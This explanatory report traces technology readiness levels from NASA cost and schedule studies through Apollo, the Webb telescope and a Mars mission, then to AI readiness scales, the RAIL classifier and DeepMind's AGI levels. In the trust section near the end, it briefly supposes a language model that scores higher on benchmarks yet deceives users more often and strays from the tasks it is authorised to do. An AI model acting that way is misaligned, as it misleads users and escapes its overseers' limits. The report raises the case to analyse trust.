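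By contrast, average project duration rose up to a gain of three levels and then fell. Alexander found that duration depended more on what a team was building than on how many levels it gained, and that whole systems took longer than single components. One possible reason is that agencies often set the length of a research project in advance and give more ambitious projects more money instead of more time. If so, the duration of a funded project is a poor measure of how long a technology takes to mature.

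Grouping projects by the number of levels gained treats a climb from 1 to 3 the same as one from 6 to 8, which is a serious drawback. Alexander wanted to study each pair of starting and finishing levels separately, but there are 36 pairs and most had too few projects. System size also affects the comparison. Projects to develop a whole system cost about $147 million on average, compared with $19 million for a subsystem, so projects that gained many levels may have been expensive partly because they were building something bigger. The tripling is therefore useful for a first budget, but it doesn't isolate the cost of gaining a level.

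These difficulties support a more modest claim by NASA engineers Rhodes and Chen that immature technology raises a programme's lifetime cost by an amount that is hard to predict.

### A whole system waits for its slowest part

Most ambitious projects need several new technologies at once, and the slowest one sets the date. In a model by Dubos and Saleh, in *Spacecraft Technology Portfolio*, the time to launch a spacecraft is

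time to launch = time for the slowest instrument + time for integration and testing + time for shipping

Suppose each instrument has an even chance of being ready within four years, independently of the others. The chance that everything is ready by then is 50 percent with one instrument, 25 percent with two, and less than 2 percent with six. The expected wait is much longer with six instruments than with one or two, even if every instrument is at the same level.

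Spacecraft with more instruments also take longer to integrate and test. Dubos and Saleh estimated from the records of 21 NASA spacecraft that this work takes about 4.8 months plus 4.5 months for each instrument, or about 9 months for one instrument and 32 months for six. A forecast based only on the average level of the parts would leave out both effects.

Some of the newest data come from programmes to modernise US nuclear warheads. In *Using Technology Readiness Levels to Predict the Future of Nuclear Weapons*, Metcalf, Schendt and Vera (2022) gathered dates for about 400 components from these programmes. They calculated how long components had taken to complete each step, then simulated many possible schedules for a new programme. They wanted to estimate when the first finished weapon would leave the factory, and to do so years before the programme had its own detailed schedule.

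They found that a programme might deliver 80 percent of its components on time and still be late because of the remaining few, which is a good reason to track every component separately. In their model, a programme finishes when 95 percent of its components have reached level 8, because they assumed that managers would work around the most difficult ones by changing the design or adding staff. That assumption matters a great deal, since those components are the most likely to cause the delay.

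Metcalf and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their data. Much of it comes from components that had already succeeded, so the estimated times are probably too short, and they say the data miss the components that made programmes late. Where a record skipped a level, they filled in a date halfway between those of the levels on either side. They also treated the steps as independent when combining their uncertainties. If El-Khoury and Kenley are right that slow early steps tend to occur together, the true range for an immature component is wider than the model's estimate.

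The meaning of the ratings may also have changed. New warhead programmes appeared to start with less mature technology than older ones, but Metcalf and colleagues couldn't tell whether the designs had become more ambitious or the reviewers stricter. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the programmes, has since introduced a more rigorous rating process. A component rated level 4 today may be further along than one rated level 4 ten years ago. If so, the old transition times would overstate how far the new component is from completion.

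Metcalf and colleagues tried the same method with manufacturing readiness levels, which grade how ready a factory is to produce a part, but these did not predict the schedule. The production sites explained that staff often set the level to match the programme's current milestone, whether or not the factory could make the part. The technology levels seemed to work better, but the real results are not public and the published charts contain altered data, so outsiders can't compare the forecasts with the dates the factories finished the weapons.

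## What the scale would have said about the Moon landing, the Webb telescope and Mars

Most of the projects in those studies aimed to improve something that already existed. On 25 May 1961, President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to a more distant goal, landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely by the end of the decade. The United States then had about 15 minutes of experience in crewed spaceflight.

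### Apollo on the day Kennedy proposed it

The scale did not exist on 25 May 1961, so the levels in the table are a reconstruction that applies Mankins's 1995 definitions to what engineers had demonstrated by then. Another reviewer could defend moving most of them up or down by one. *Stages to Saturn* (Bilstein, 1980), NASA's history of Apollo's rockets, gives the evidence for the two rows on engines.

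| Technology | Evidence by 25 May 1961 | Level | First success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large first-stage engine (F-1) | In April a full-size thrust chamber had reached 1.64 million pounds of thrust on a test stand, but combustion was unstable in longer firings | 4–5 | November 1967, first Saturn V flight |
| Hydrogen upper stages | The small RL-10 engine had run on the ground since 1959; the much larger J-2 existed only as experimental parts | 3–5 | November 1963 with the RL-10; February 1966 with the J-2 |
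| Onboard guidance | Polaris missiles could steer themselves for a few minutes; guidance to the Moon was a matter of design studies | 3–4 | December 1968, Apollo 8 |
| Crewed flight | Yuri Gagarin had orbited the Earth once; Alan Shepard had flown for 15 minutes without reaching orbit | 5–7 | December 1965, two weeks in orbit on Gemini 7 |
| Orbital rendezvous | Calculations and simulations | 2–3 | December 1965, Gemini 6 and 7 |
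| Return at lunar speed | Heat shields had survived re-entry from Earth orbit, but a capsule returning from the Moon has about twice the energy | 3–4 | November 1967, Apollo 4, without a crew |
| Landing on the Moon | A Soviet probe had crashed there in 1959 | 2 | February 1966, Luna 9, without a crew; July 1969, Apollo 11 |

Level 4 or level 5 is defensible for the F-1. A first-stage engine starts at ground level, so a test stand is close to its real surroundings, and a full-size thrust chamber that reaches the required thrust there could count as level 5. A stricter reviewer would assign level 4, because the April test covered only the thrust chamber and the contractor, Rocketdyne, had not solved the instability. Bilstein reports that a member of the President's Science Advisory Committee thought in early 1961 that the engine might be too big to work.

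Crewed flight has the widest range of possible ratings. Gagarin's capsule would have rated a 9 for one orbit of the Earth, but Apollo needed a different capsule for a trip of more than a week. Under NASA's handbook, even hardware that has already flown goes back to 5 in a new environment.

By the weakest-link rule, Apollo was at level 2 when Kennedy set its deadline, because nobody had done more than think about how to land. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed eight years and eight weeks later. NASA programmes that began at level 4 have overrun their schedules by 78 percent on average, and a delay of that size would have pushed the landing from Kennedy's deadline, the end of 1969, to 1976.

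The levels were also a poor guide to which technologies would take longest. Rendezvous started at level 2 or 3 and worked in orbit nearly two years before the F-1 first flew. Part of that gap arose because the engine couldn't fly until the rest of its rocket was ready. But unstable combustion destroyed an F-1 in June 1962 and two more by the following January, and Rocketdyne was still working on the problem in mid-1964. The Saturn V's second stage, which burned hydrogen in five J-2 engines, ran so late that NASA nearly missed the deadline, according to American Spacecraft's *Building Saturn*, which reprints part of a NASA history.

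### A lander that nobody had planned

A list of critical technologies drawn up in May 1961 could not have included the lunar module, the small craft that took two astronauts down to the surface, because NASA had not decided how to land. Its planners came to favour direct flight, in which the whole spacecraft would land and later take off for home. John Houbolt, an engineer at NASA's Langley centre, kept arguing that the main ship should stay in orbit around the Moon and send down only a small lander, which would then have to find the ship again. Seamans (2005), who was NASA's general manager at the time, recounts in *Project Apollo* that he had Houbolt's idea re-examined even though extensive analysis had already pointed to direct flight. NASA chose Houbolt's method in July 1962.

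Whether a technology is critical depends on the design. Reviewers who assumed direct flight would have listed a far heavier lander and probably a rocket larger than the Saturn V. They might have left out rendezvous, so it is in the table partly because of hindsight.

The change of plan didn't raise the level of any technology, and it made the mission depend on a rendezvous around the Moon when nobody had yet attempted a rendezvous anywhere. But it brought the landing closer, because one Saturn V could now carry everything the crew needed. A scale that rates technologies one at a time can't measure that kind of progress.

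### What the levels leave out

Past cases are hard to learn from without knowing how well each effort was funded. In the NASA paper *Schedule Risks Due to Delays in Advanced Technology Development*, Reeves, Kayat and Lim recommend asking whether a technology had the right amount of money, was developed in a crash effort, or received only minimal funding until more became available. Apollo was a crash effort. At its peak it took 32 percent of all federal research and development spending, by Seamans's figure, and some 300,000 people and 20,000 companies worked on it.

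The Moon program also had political priority. Seamans recalls that Kennedy and his successor, Lyndon Johnson, squeezed the rest of the budget to pay for it. James Webb, who ran NASA for most of the 1960s, told congressional committees that even a small cut would rule out a landing within the decade.

The money let NASA work on many things at once. Gemini crews practised rendezvous and long flights while contractors were still building the Saturn V. When F-1 engines began to explode, NASA and Rocketdyne each set up a special group, brought in university researchers and tried one injector after another (the injector is the plate that sprays fuel and oxygen into the engine). But NASA had no backup engine. In January 1963 the head of its crewed programme asked whether it was time to start developing one, and the engineers persuaded him that it would only distract them from fixing the F-1.

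NASA also saved time by accepting risk. Wernher von Braun's rocket team wanted to fly each stage separately before combining them. George Mueller, who took over the crewed programme in 1963, had them fly the complete Saturn V from the start. On its second test, in April 1968, the second stage shut down early and the third stage failed. The next Saturn V took three astronauts around the Moon that December. A cautious reviewer would have hesitated to call that rocket level 8, and waiting for another successful test might well have taken months that NASA could not spare.

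It also mattered that no part of the plan depended on discovering a new law of nature. Physicists could already calculate the path to the Moon and the fuel needed to get there, and the Russian theorist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had proposed burning hydrogen with oxygen in a rocket in 1903. A concept that does depend on an undiscovered law can also be at level 2.

Even so, the engineers did not understand everything they built. Von Braun wrote in November 1962 that ten years of research had not adequately explained combustion instability, which left the industry with "almost a completely empirical approach" to designing injectors. The engineers could still solve the problem because they had a clear test. They set off a small bomb inside a running engine and watched whether the combustion settled down again. Theory mattered less here than being able to fail repeatedly on the ground and see the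 result at once.

The Soviet Union offers a rough comparison. In May 1961 it was ahead of the United States in crewed flight, but neither country had made a soft landing on the Moon, so a reviewer would have put Soviet readiness for a crewed landing at level 2 as well. The Soviet Moon rocket, the N-1, failed on all four of its launches between 1969 and 1972, and no cosmonaut ever reached the Moon. The United States started at the same level and landed a crew in eight years, though the two countries differed in far more than funding.

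### The Webb telescope at level 6

The James Webb Space Telescope is close to the opposite case, because its builders matured the technology first. It has a segmented 6.5-metre mirror and a five-layer sunshield the size of a tennis court, which keeps the instruments at about −230 °C. Both had to fold up inside the rocket and open in space.

NASA invested early in ten technologies essential to the Webb telescope. For the mirror, it funded studies by five companies from 1999, had three of them develop designs, and chose beryllium over glass in 2003. An independent team reviewed all ten technologies in late January 2007, more than a year before the usual time. *NASA Review Board Validates New Technologies*, a statement from the main contractor, Northrop Grumman, says nine had reached level 6 and the tenth, a cooler for one of the instruments, would reach it within months. Decker's *James Webb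 Space Telescope (JWST) Technology Discussion For APPEL Forum* (2008) reports that the team's written assessment, dated April 2007, confirmed level 6 for all ten. The claim that all ten had reached level 6 therefore holds for early 2007, though not quite for January.

The early review was meant to protect the budget. A NASA scientist quoted in *New Technologies for James Webb Space Telescope Approved Early* (2007) said that technology maturing late was a common reason for rising costs, and hoped the review would help to manage that problem.

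| | Plan in 2006–2007 | Review in 2010 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | June 2013 | September 2015 at the earliest | 25 December 2021 |
| Cost | $4.5 billion | At least $6.5 billion | About $10 billion |

At the January 2007 review, the Webb telescope was expected to launch in about six and a half years, but it took almost fifteen. Its schedule slipped by roughly 130 percent, compared with an average of 20 percent for NASA programmes that began at level 6. Apollo started at level 2 and took little more than half as long as the telescope did after its review.

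Reviewers had warned of the first cause. GAO's *NASA's James Webb Space Telescope* (2006) describes an independent assessment from April of that year, which found that the project had only $29 million in uncommitted reserves for 2006 to 2010, about 1.5 percent of its budget for those years. The assessors thought a project this complex should hold 25 to 30 percent in reserve overall, and Webb had about 19. They concluded that the budget could not support a launch in 2013. NASA therefore had a warning that the date was wrong nine months before the technologies passed their review, but readiness levels could not have shown the problem because they don't measure budget reserves.

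In 2010, after costs had risen again, a senator asked for another independent review. The panel concluded in NASA's *JWST-ICRP Final Report* that the problem was "budgeting and program management, not technical performance". NASA had approved a budget below the most probable cost, with too little in reserve each year. The panel's chair wrote in a covering letter, NASA's *Independent Comprehensive Review Panel*, that the project was in very good technical shape. Space.com reported the panel's new launch date and cost in *NASA's Webb Space Telescope Mired By Budget Woes From the Start*, and both proved far too optimistic.

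Later delays had more to do with hardware. Two of the ten approved technologies caused trouble, as NASA had to replace degrading infrared detectors and the cooler arrived well behind schedule. Then, during tests in 2017 and 2018, the sunshield tore and some of its fasteners came loose, and technicians damaged thruster valves by cleaning them with the wrong solvent. A second independent board reported in 2018 that human errors, excessive optimism and the system's complexity had all contributed.

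Reviewers had rated the coated film used in the sunshield, but the list of ten had no separate item for unfolding five layers of that film and pulling them tight enough to avoid wrinkles without ripping them. GAO had described that difficulty in 2006. Level 6 applied to pieces of the observatory, and GAO had also pointed out that no test chamber in the United States could hold the whole thing, so engineers would have to test it in pieces and rely on computer models for the rest.

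The ratings were fairly sound, since all ten technologies went on to work in space. The early investment may also have prevented even worse delays, though one telescope isn't enough to prove that. But it would have been a mistake to treat ten ratings of 6 as evidence that the telescope would launch in 2013.

### A crewed flight to Mars by 2033

In 2017 Congress ordered an independent study of whether NASA could send people to Mars in 2033. NASA gave the job to the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a research centre that advises the federal government. The institute's report, *Evaluation of a Human Mission to Mars by 2033* (Linck, Crane and colleagues, 2019), examined a trip of about 1,100 days in which four astronauts would orbit Mars without landing and then return to Earth.

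The researchers took NASA's plans as given. The Space Launch System (SLS), a large rocket, and the Orion capsule would carry crews to the Gateway, a small station orbiting the Moon. There NASA would prepare a new ship, the Deep Space Transport, for the journey to Mars. The researchers interviewed NASA and industry staff, read NASA's technology roadmaps and rated each system's risk as low, medium or high. The ratings were qualitative because the researchers lacked the detailed information needed to calculate probabilities.

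Readiness levels helped identify the weak points in the technology for a Mars mission. The International Space Station recovers about 42 percent of the oxygen in the carbon dioxide its crew breathes out, while the Mars ship would need to recover at least 75 percent. In 2015, NASA rated the technology for that at level 2. Many of the technologies for an advanced spacesuit were at level 4. NASA had not assigned a level to food that stays nutritious for three years.

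The risk ratings depended on more than the readiness levels. Linck and colleagues considered life support the greatest technical risk partly because hardly anyone outside NASA wanted such a system, whereas other difficult technologies had several possible designs and other customers who might help develop them.

NASA's human exploration office preferred technologies to reach level 7 or higher before it built them into a spacecraft. Linck and colleagues took this to mean testing prototypes in a relevant environment before the preliminary design review, a standard closer to Mankins's level 6. Their schedule put that review for the Mars ship at the end of 2026.

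The dates came from sources other than the levels: the usual length of each phase of a NASA project, estimates that several propulsion technologies would need five-year development programmes, and the movements of the planets, which allow an efficient departure only about every 26 months. The ship would launch in 2033, make a year-long trial voyage near the Moon from 2034 and return to the Gateway for a refit in 2036.

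| Departure for Mars | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2033 | Infeasible | Critical technologies would have to finish testing by 2022, the year NASA planned to start testing the new life-support system |
| 2035 | Possible, but at high risk | A delay in any one of several test programmes could hold up the ship |
| 2037 | Earliest feasible date | Requires a small budget increase or a smoother spread of costs |
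| 2039 | More realistic | Allows for delays or budget shortfalls |

A landing would follow in the 2040s. Linck and colleagues estimated that the orbital mission would cost about $121 billion in 2017 dollars, including almost $34 billion NASA had already spent on the rocket, the capsule and their ground systems.

The astronauts were another source of doubt, which a hardware scale doesn't cover. Doctors know little about how three years of combined radiation, weightlessness and isolation would affect a crew. The trial voyage could provide some answers, but so late that redesigning the ship in response would be expensive and slow.

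The study's finding that 2033 was infeasible depends on its assumptions about money and applies only to the plans NASA had in 2019. It considered a flat budget and one that grew by 1.9 percent a year, and with ambitions and funding both fixed, "the only remaining variable is schedule". A similar study in May 1961, with NASA's budget held steady, would almost certainly have ruled out a Moon landing by 1969. Linck and colleagues checked what would happen if NASA started on the ship earlier and flew more than one crew a year, but 2033 was still infeasible because the technology tests would finish too late. They did not examine a crash programme on Apollo's scale or a route that bypassed the Gateway, and NASA had not asked them to.

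Even the later dates now look optimistic. The study projected the first SLS flight for mid-2020, but it took place in November 2022. The first module of the Gateway, due for launch in 2022, had not launched by the end of 2025.

Later assessments have not settled on a date. A workshop report quoted in Universe Today's *The 9th Annual Achieving Mars Workshop Report Has Been Released* called the 2033 opportunity "not to be dismissed lightly", provided a crew could be ready, but participants disagreed on whether a first mission that only orbited Mars would be worthwhile. MIT AeroAstro's *Committee co-chaired by Prof. Dava Newman issues a new roadmap* describes a study that favours starting with a 30-day landing, followed by a cargo delivery and then a 300-day stay. That plan would need a lander and an ascent vehicle on the first trip, and Linck and colleagues had rated the technologies for operating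 on the Martian surface as high risk or worse.

The Belfer Center's *Parallel Burn* (2025) recommends using Artemis, NASA's current Moon programme, to demonstrate technology for Mars, and building a Mars mission in phases based on technology readiness. Planners would then use the levels to decide when to move from one phase to the next, rather than to forecast the year of the mission.

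## Readiness scales adapted to software and AI systems

SHA-1, a method for fingerprinting data, reached level 9 but later became unsafe because computing got cheaper. Héder points out that the scale has no level for a technology in that state, and wants every level assigned to an information technology to include a date and a description of its environment.

He also suggests that the scale works better in more physical fields. It has been useful in manufacturing, energy and most weapons, but he doubts that it suits cyber warfare. Under NASA's handbook, a technology's level drops when its environment changes, but the environment usually changes because someone has decided to send the hardware somewhere new. Software's environment can change without anyone moving the software, and nobody may think to reassess it.

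### Data, chance and unfamiliar inputs

Most modern AI systems learn from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026) argue in *RAIL* that a scale made for predictable hardware and software suits these systems badly because their behaviour depends on data, involves chance, and can get worse without warning when the inputs stop resembling the training examples.

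Facial recognition shows how much training data matter. According to *AI Watch* (Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues, 2022), the most popular collections of training photographs were up to 90 percent white and up to 75 percent male. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested facial recognition systems, the rate at which they accepted the wrong person varied between racial groups by a factor of up to 100. Two companies that trained identical code on different photographs could sell products with different faults.

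The inputs to face recognition changed in March 2020, when people began wearing medical masks, and most of the systems then in use could not handle a half-hidden face. NIST later tested about 200 of them on border photographs with artificial masks added. Even the versions that developers had revised for the pandemic failed to authenticate between 10 and 40 percent of the masked faces. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues put recognition of masked faces at levels 1 to 4 and checking an uncovered face against a passport photograph at level 9.

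A demonstration is harder to interpret when its outcome depends partly on chance. A chatbot may answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. An AI system that completes a task in 95 percent of attempts will probably succeed in a single demonstration, but it has only a 60 percent chance of succeeding ten times in a row. The level definitions require a "demonstration" but don't specify how many attempts it should include.

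### Readiness against generality

*AI Watch* (Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo, 2020), published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, was one of the first thorough attempts to apply the scale to AI. It kept the nine levels and added a second measure, generality, which is the range of tasks or situations one AI system can handle. It argues that a technology such as machine translation has no single level. Software that gives the rough meaning of a web page was already at 9, but software that translates any text well, including literature, was at 1.

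Readiness-versus-generality charts show generality along the bottom, in layers from narrow to broad, and readiness up the side. Each layer includes everything in the layers before it. A robot vacuum cleaner reached level 9 because its makers limited it to cleaning the floor. A robot that also picks things up, cleans underneath and puts them back, with children and pets around, would be at a much lower level. Readiness therefore usually falls as generality increases, and the line slopes down to the right.

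To place a point on the chart, the researchers looked through publications and products for the best system in the world. They ignored the average because competitors quickly copy digital technology. A panel of specialists then checked the ratings, and where the evidence was unclear or people disagreed, the researchers gave a range. This is how they rated virtual assistants such as Siri and Alexa, with the same results in 2020 and 2022:

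| Layer | What the assistant can handle | Level in 2020 and 2022 | Assistants in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Written queries on one subject, with stock answers | 9 | Still common on customer-service websites |
| 2 | Spoken questions on many subjects, with newly composed answers | 7–9 | Ordinary consumer products |
| 3 | Open-ended conversation on any subject, learning the user's routines and anticipating requests | 1–3 | Consumer products discuss almost any subject and can remember a user's preferences, but anticipate requests less well |

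The rating for the third layer went out of date quickly. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the same year the second edition came out. A reviewer in 2026 could reasonably put open-ended conversation at level 9, since people use it every day. A stricter reviewer might put the whole layer at 7 because it also includes anticipating what the user wants. Either way, the technology rose at least four levels in about four years. The researchers had not expected even this layer to involve complex reasoning, but assistants now write and test whole programs.

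Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also hoped to forecast progress from the shape of the line. They took a gentle slope as a sign that the basic ideas exist and the remaining work is mostly engineering, and a steep drop as a sign that someone still has to make a discovery. The line for assistants dropped steeply after the second layer, though the researchers added that heavy investment might raise the third layer quickly. The line for self-driving cars was flatter, which they considered more promising. But open-ended assistants then reached users around the world within months, while driverless taxis have spread city by city.

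The slope is a weak guide partly because it depends on where the researchers draw the layers. They acknowledge that splitting one layer into two or three can turn a steep drop into a gentle slope. Each technology also has its own layers, so the third layer for translation can't be compared with the third layer for assistants.

The rule of rating the best system was also hard to follow. The 2022 edition describes driverless taxis that Waymo, a self-driving car company, had been running in the suburbs of Phoenix since late 2020. Yet it puts cars that need no driver within a limited area at levels 4 to 7, most commonly 5, partly because almost no country had laws that let companies sell them. Under the researchers' rule, a working taxi service should have been rated at least 7, and arguably 9 for those suburbs.

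Even so, the main idea of the charts is sound, and it shows a common way of overstating progress. A team can reach a high level by choosing a narrow problem that suits its methods, and the researchers warn that funding calls encourage this when they require a high level. The resulting technology may not work on any other problem. Saying only that an AI technology is at level 9 leaves out how much of the job it can do.

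The researchers also considered deriving levels from benchmark scores. A benchmark that resembles a laboratory test might support level 5 or 6, and one that uses real cases might support level 8. But a face recognition system that scores 70 percent might make nearly all its errors on blurred pictures. It may then be ready for clear pictures and useless for blurred ones, which nobody could tell from the score alone. The researchers thought the pass mark should be much higher, perhaps 99 percent, and noted that developers can tune a system to a benchmark without improving it at the real task. They left converting scores to levels for future work.

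### Machine-learning levels that can go down

Lavin and colleagues took a different approach in *Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems* (2022). They rewrote the levels as a process for engineering teams to follow, starting from 0. Vasquez and colleagues match each step to the ordinary scale:

| Machine-learning level | What the team has done | Nearest ordinary level |
|---|---|---|
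| 0 | Worked out the theory, without experiments | 1 |
| 1 | Run exploratory experiments on sample or artificial data | 2 |
| 2 | Shown that the principle works on benchmarks or in simulation | 3 |
| 3 | Joined the model, its data and its interfaces in well-built prototype code | 4 |
| 4 | Tested it on messy real data for a particular use | 5 |
| 5 | Shown it working as part of a larger system to people outside the research team | 6 |
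| 6 | Turned it into an application | 7 |
| 7 | Connected it to the systems it will work with | 7 |
| 8 | Passed the final tests before release | 8 |
| 9 | Kept it in use while monitoring its performance | 9 |

AI researchers usually announce progress with a benchmark result, which only brings a technology to level 2. On this scale, most of the work comes later, in handling real data and fitting the model into a larger system. Researchers hand the technology to product developers at level 5, and many projects fail at that stage.

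Before a project moves up a level, reviewers from several disciplines check it against the requirements for its level. A standard card goes with the technology and records what the team has established so far, so people who join later don't have to rely on the memory of those who built it.

Reviewers can also send a project back to a lower level, which Lavin and colleagues call a "switchback". Suppose a grower's software has worked well for a year at finding ripe tomatoes in photographs, but starts to miss fruit when the grower plants a yellow variety. That part of the system returns to level 4 while the developers collect new photographs and test the retrained model on them. Lavin and colleagues treat going back as a normal part of development, whereas ordinary readiness levels usually fall because someone discovers that an earlier rating was wrong.

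Level 9 requires the team to monitor for changes in the incoming data and for falling performance, and to have a way to retrain the model. In the version that Vasquez and colleagues built from this scale, a product launched without any monitoring stays at level 8. This requirement partly answers Héder's objection, because continuous monitoring keeps the rating current, while a dated certificate shows only when someone last checked the technology. Monitoring would probably not have revealed that SHA-1 had become unsafe, though, because a fingerprinting method still produces correct fingerprints after forgery becomes affordable.

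Vasquez and colleagues note that assigning a readiness level depends on internal records, which developers rarely publish. Investors and regulators who have only a published description of a model therefore often can't use the scale, though a company can still apply it to its own models.

### RAIL, a classifier made of language models

Vasquez and two colleagues at Mexico's Instituto Politécnico Nacional tried to solve that problem with RAIL, which they presented in August 2026. It takes a written description of an AI project and assigns the project a level from 1 to 9. They first merged the Joint Research Centre's levels and Lavin's with a scheme by Eljasik-Swoboda and colleagues that rates, among other things, the quality and legality of a project's data.

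RAIL uses eight agents, each a language model with a narrow task. The first looks for the most realistic setting in which the technology has worked and proposes a level. It must ignore plans and promises, and if the description claims more than the evidence covers, it has to rate the broad claim. Six other agents each look for one kind of weakness:

- an unclear purpose or no criteria for success
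- missing data
- poor or unbalanced data
- doubts about whether the team may legally use the data
- missing expert knowledge
- a poorly chosen or poorly tested algorithm

Each of the six sets a cap of 9, 6 or 4, where 9 means that it found no problem. To set a lower cap, it must quote the passage that describes the weakness. An ordinary computer program then applies a version of the weakest-link rule:

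level = the lowest of (proposed level, six caps, regulatory cap)

The regulatory cap is 7 if the project is in a regulated field and has no stated certification, and 9 otherwise. The eighth agent reviews the result and may lower it but never raise it. Vasquez and colleagues did the calculation outside the language models because, when a single model did everything, an impressive result tended to outweigh a serious flaw.

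They tested RAIL on ten master's and doctoral theses from one research centre, mostly in robotics and computer vision. They also had a single language model rate the same theses in one step under three different scales:

| Scale and method | Average level | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Mankins's original levels, single model | 4.7 | 4–6 |
| Joint Research Centre's levels, single model | 6.2 | 4–7 |
| Merged scale, single model | 4.7 | 3–5 |
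| Merged scale, RAIL | 4.5 | 3–5 |

They report no accuracy figure because no experts had rated the theses, so the results show how the methods differ but not which one is right. The nearest equivalent comes from an earlier language-model assistant by Betancourt and colleagues, which used the ordinary scale. It matched the experts exactly on four of eight real prototypes and was one level off on three.

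The large effect of the wording is still informative. With the Joint Research Centre's levels, the model rated six of the ten theses at level 7, which requires a prototype in real use. One of them, from 2009, had reconstructed the shape of a single object with a real camera. The model's response acknowledged that one object was little evidence but still gave the thesis a 7. Student projects rarely get that far, so these ratings are probably too high, though this may be due more to the model or the prompt than to the scale.

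RAIL differed from the single model on the merged scale in only two cases, both times giving a 4 where the single model gave a 5. One was a thesis on detecting tomatoes, whose author had written that the real test images were unevenly divided between categories. The agent responsible for data quality found that sentence, which the single model had missed, and capped the thesis at 4.

Vasquez and colleagues take RAIL's caution as a sign that it avoids exaggeration. But they designed it so that the caps and the final review can only lower the proposed level, and a classifier that gave every thesis a 4 would look cautious too. RAIL also counts missing information neither for nor against a thesis, to stop the agents from inventing faults. The student who admitted the flaw in the tomato data lost a level, and would probably have kept it by not mentioning the flaw. That does little harm in a study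 of old theses, but applicants for funding would soon learn to leave out such flaws.

### Trust as a separate scale

All these scales measure whether a system works. In *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022), a group from the US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office (which runs American spy satellites), also consider whether people are justified in relying on it. They argue that the original scale assumes a human controller with values and an understanding of the situation. A spacecraft that makes its own decisions takes over some of that person's authority, so they rate it separately for readiness and for trust.

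The readiness scale resembles the ordinary one, with extra criteria for how the system works with its operators. The trust scale depends on who finds the system's performance both acceptable and understandable:

| Trust level | Who is satisfied |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | The designer |
| 3–4 | A tester, and by level 4 under varied conditions that could cause errors |
| 5–7 | An operator, first in simulation, then in a relevant environment, then in real use |
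| 8 | An operator, under varied conditions, including some known to cause errors |
| 9 | The whole community of operators |

People who trust a system more than its readiness justifies rely on it and it fails them, while people who trust it less than it deserves leave a good system switched off. Hobbs and colleagues cite a study in which one pilot thought that a single mistake by an automatic system would lead most pilots to turn it off.

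Operators can build trust in a system gradually by letting it choose an action and stopping it before it acts. Engineers introduced AEGIS, software that chooses scientific targets for a Mars rover, in roughly this way, letting it carry out more steps each time. Hobbs and colleagues suggest something similar for a satellite that has taught itself to dock. At level 7, the real satellite would practise in orbit by approaching a spacecraft simulated by a computer on the ground, so the two could not collide.

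One weakness of the trust scale is that people can be satisfied with a system that doesn't deserve their trust. Hobbs and colleagues note that people tend to assume at first that a machine is perfect, then lose confidence sharply when it makes a mistake. A system that has not yet failed in front of its operators could therefore get a high rating. Testing under conditions likely to cause errors reduces this risk, but only if the testers can think of those conditions.

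A system can work and still be far from fit to rely on. Vasquez and colleagues describe a national security scale by Browne and colleagues that sets minimum standards for areas such as governance, data and alignment (whether a system does what its developers and users intend). In their case studies, some commercial systems at level 9 on the ordinary scale scored as low as 1 on this one.

A language model could show the same gap before anyone outside the company has used it. Suppose a developer finds in testing that a new model beats the previous one on every benchmark, but deceives users more often and strays from the tasks it is authorised to do. Neither fault means that the model lacks ability, and a higher benchmark score would fix neither. On the trust scale, a model whose testers find its behaviour unacceptable has not reached level 3. If the developer sets the standard and runs the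 tests itself, outsiders may learn that the model fell short but not by how much.

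## Levels and scores proposed for progress toward AGI

A scale for AGI has to cover a system that can do almost any mental work, whereas a readiness level for a tomato detector or a docking satellite covers a single job. Its designers must therefore decide which tasks count, which people to compare the system with, and how to combine the results. Researchers have published several such scales since 2023. Most resemble readiness levels in that their steps have no fixed size. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, instead measures progress in hours of human work, and many forecasters start from its figures.

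### Google DeepMind's levels

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, proposes rating AI systems on performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does compared with adults who have the relevant skill. Generality is the range of tasks on which it does that well, rated as either narrow or general.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems in 2023 | General systems in 2023 |
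|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2 Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3 Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | None |
| 4 Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5 Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

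Level 0 is for tools without AI, such as calculators. A general system's level is the highest one it reaches on most tasks, so a few failures don't lower its level as they would under the weakest-link rule. The chatbots of 2023 wrote short essays and simple code at level 2, but they were at level 1 on most tasks, including mathematics. Morris and colleagues thought that level 2, "Competent AGI", best matched what most people had meant by AGI.

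They arrived at the scale by comparing nine earlier definitions of AGI, from which they drew six principles:

- Judge what a system can do, not how it does it.
- Measure both generality and performance.
- Require mental tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but not physical ones.
- Count what a system could do, whether or not anyone has put it to use.
- Choose tasks that people value in real life, even if they are hard to score automatically.
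- Describe a path with stages instead of a single endpoint.

The fourth principle is the opposite of NASA's practice, where a technology reaches level 9 only by working on a real mission. Morris and colleagues didn't want legal or social obstacles to deployment to affect a rating. They acknowledged that this can give a system a higher rating than its performance for typical users would justify. They rated the image generator Dall-E 2 as Expert because its pictures were better than most people could draw, but thought it might be only Competent in practice, since most users couldn't write instructions that produced its best pictures.

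Autonomy has its own scale, from 0, where a person does everything, to 5, where the AI acts alone. At levels 1 to 4, the AI serves in turn as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator and an expert that leads the work. Greater ability makes more autonomy possible, but designers can still choose less. A hospital could use a system rated Expert for performance only as a consultant, without changing that rating.

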